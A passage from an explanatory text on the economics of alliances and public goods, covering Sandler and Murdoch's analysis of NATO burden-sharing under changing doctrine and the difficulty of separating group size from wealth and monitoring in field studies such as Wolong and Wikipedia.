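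Thinning depends on where the members are located as well as how many there are. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, where defending each side of a country costs 1. Separately, they pay 4 each, or 12 in total. As allies, they no longer need to guard the borders between them, and the total falls to 8. The middle country has a strong bargaining position because the other two share no border and would save nothing by allying without it.

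On this reasoning, Sandler and Murdoch judged the Baltic states unlikely to join NATO, since only Lithuania shared a border with an existing member, and that border was 91 km long. All three joined in 2004. Thinning may still have been a real drawback, but it did not determine which countries were admitted.

Armed forces can produce a third kind of benefit, which reaches only the country that pays for them. Sandler and Murdoch's examples include British operations in the Falkland Islands and the Greek and Turkish forces on Cyprus. When a country can get a larger share of the benefits only by paying for them, it can rely less on its allies, and its spending should match its gains more closely.

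### How burdens changed with NATO's doctrine

Sandler and Murdoch test this theory using changes in military doctrine, because doctrine affects which weapons matter. Until 1966, NATO relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, a good that allies share without dividing it. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine under which it would answer an attack in proportion and escalate only if necessary. Conventional and nuclear forces then had to work together, and an ally that neglected its own troops could become a weak point that invited attack.

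| Period | What changed | Expected effect on the undivided share of benefits | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–66 | Threat of nuclear retaliation | High | Larger members paid disproportionately much in 1964 |
| 1967–80 | Flexible response, with a larger role for troops | Falls | Spending roughly matched benefits |
| 1981–90 | New nuclear weapons, plans to strike behind the front line | Rises somewhat | Spending still roughly matched benefits |
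| 1990–99 | Crisis management, including outside Europe | Rises gradually | No disproportionate burden on larger members |
| 1999–2010 | Expansion and distant operations | Rises further | Richer members paid more than their share from 2004, on a broad measure |

Sandler and Murdoch tested whether richer members of the alliance spent a larger share of their income, and whether members' shares of total spending matched their shares of the benefits. In the 1990s they found no significant link between income and the share of it spent, although the correlation rose slightly towards the end of the decade. There was still a significant match between members' shares of spending and benefits. Sandler and Murdoch expected larger members to bear a disproportionate burden later, as the new doctrine affected spending and the alliance took in more countries.

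Todd Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu later extended the analysis to 1999–2010 and described the alliance as two-tiered. According to PoliSciData's summary, their broader measure of security spending shows that richer members bore part of the burden of poorer ones from 2004. They found that most members' spending still depended more on the length of their exposed borders and the risk of terrorism than on the size of their economies and populations.

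The timing fits the 2000 forecast, but doctrine was not the only thing that changed. After the Cold War, the larger members cut their forces more than the smaller ones did, which alone would have removed a disproportionate burden for a while. Seven countries with small economies joined in 2004, the year the new pattern appears, and by then the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. The early flexible response years are stronger evidence for the theory because burdens evened out after the doctrine changed, although that is still one change in one alliance.

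Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the main threat to NATO has again been an attack on its own territory. By NATO's estimates for 2024, Poland spent 4.1 per cent of its national income on defence and Estonia 3.4 per cent, about the same as the United States, while Italy spent 1.5 per cent and Spain 1.3 per cent. The pure public good model cannot easily explain why Estonia, one of the smallest members, spent more than twice as large a share as Italy. A member with an exposed border gains from having its own troops there, as the theory of thinning implies. But Estonia and Poland also have recent memories of Soviet domination and would probably feel more threatened than Spain even if NATO could defend every border equally well.

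### What varies together in the field

The three studies measure different things, so together they do not establish that larger groups contribute more to undivided goods and less to divided ones. Yang and colleagues count the households that actually share a parcel, and they point out that Olson meant the number of potential members. Zhang and Zhu's group includes people who only read. Olson and Zeckhauser compare members of one alliance by relative wealth, so group size is the same for all of them.

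Differences in wealth make it especially hard to isolate the effect of group size. In NATO, a country's wealth affects both how much it values defence and how easily it can pay. At Wolong, household income had no significant effect on patrolling, but the reserve's payments limited how much work was worthwhile for rich and poor households alike. A larger group may also include more unusually rich or enthusiastic people, as in Oliver and Marwell's example of the computer network, so someone comparing it with a small group could mistake the effect of a few rich members for an effect of numbers.

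Monitoring also differs. Wolong has inspectors and checkpoints, Wikipedia keeps a public record of each edit, and NATO publishes its members' budgets but has no power to fine those who spend too little. If large groups at Wolong shirk more than large groups on Wikipedia, it may be because a missed patrol in a remote valley is hard to notice, rather than because the forest is congestible. Many commons are both congestible and hard to monitor, since the people who use a large forest are spread out and hard to watch.

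A field study could separate some of these influences if administrators varied them deliberately. The Wolong reserve, for example, could randomly assign households to small and large groups. Some large groups would get a large parcel, and others a parcel small enough that each patrol protected the same fraction of it as in a small group. Comparing small groups with large groups on large parcels would show the combined effect of group size and the dilution of each patrol. Comparing small groups with large groups on small parcels would show the effect of group size alone. Yang and colleagues think such a trial is unlikely at Wolong, which China treats as a showcase for conservation.
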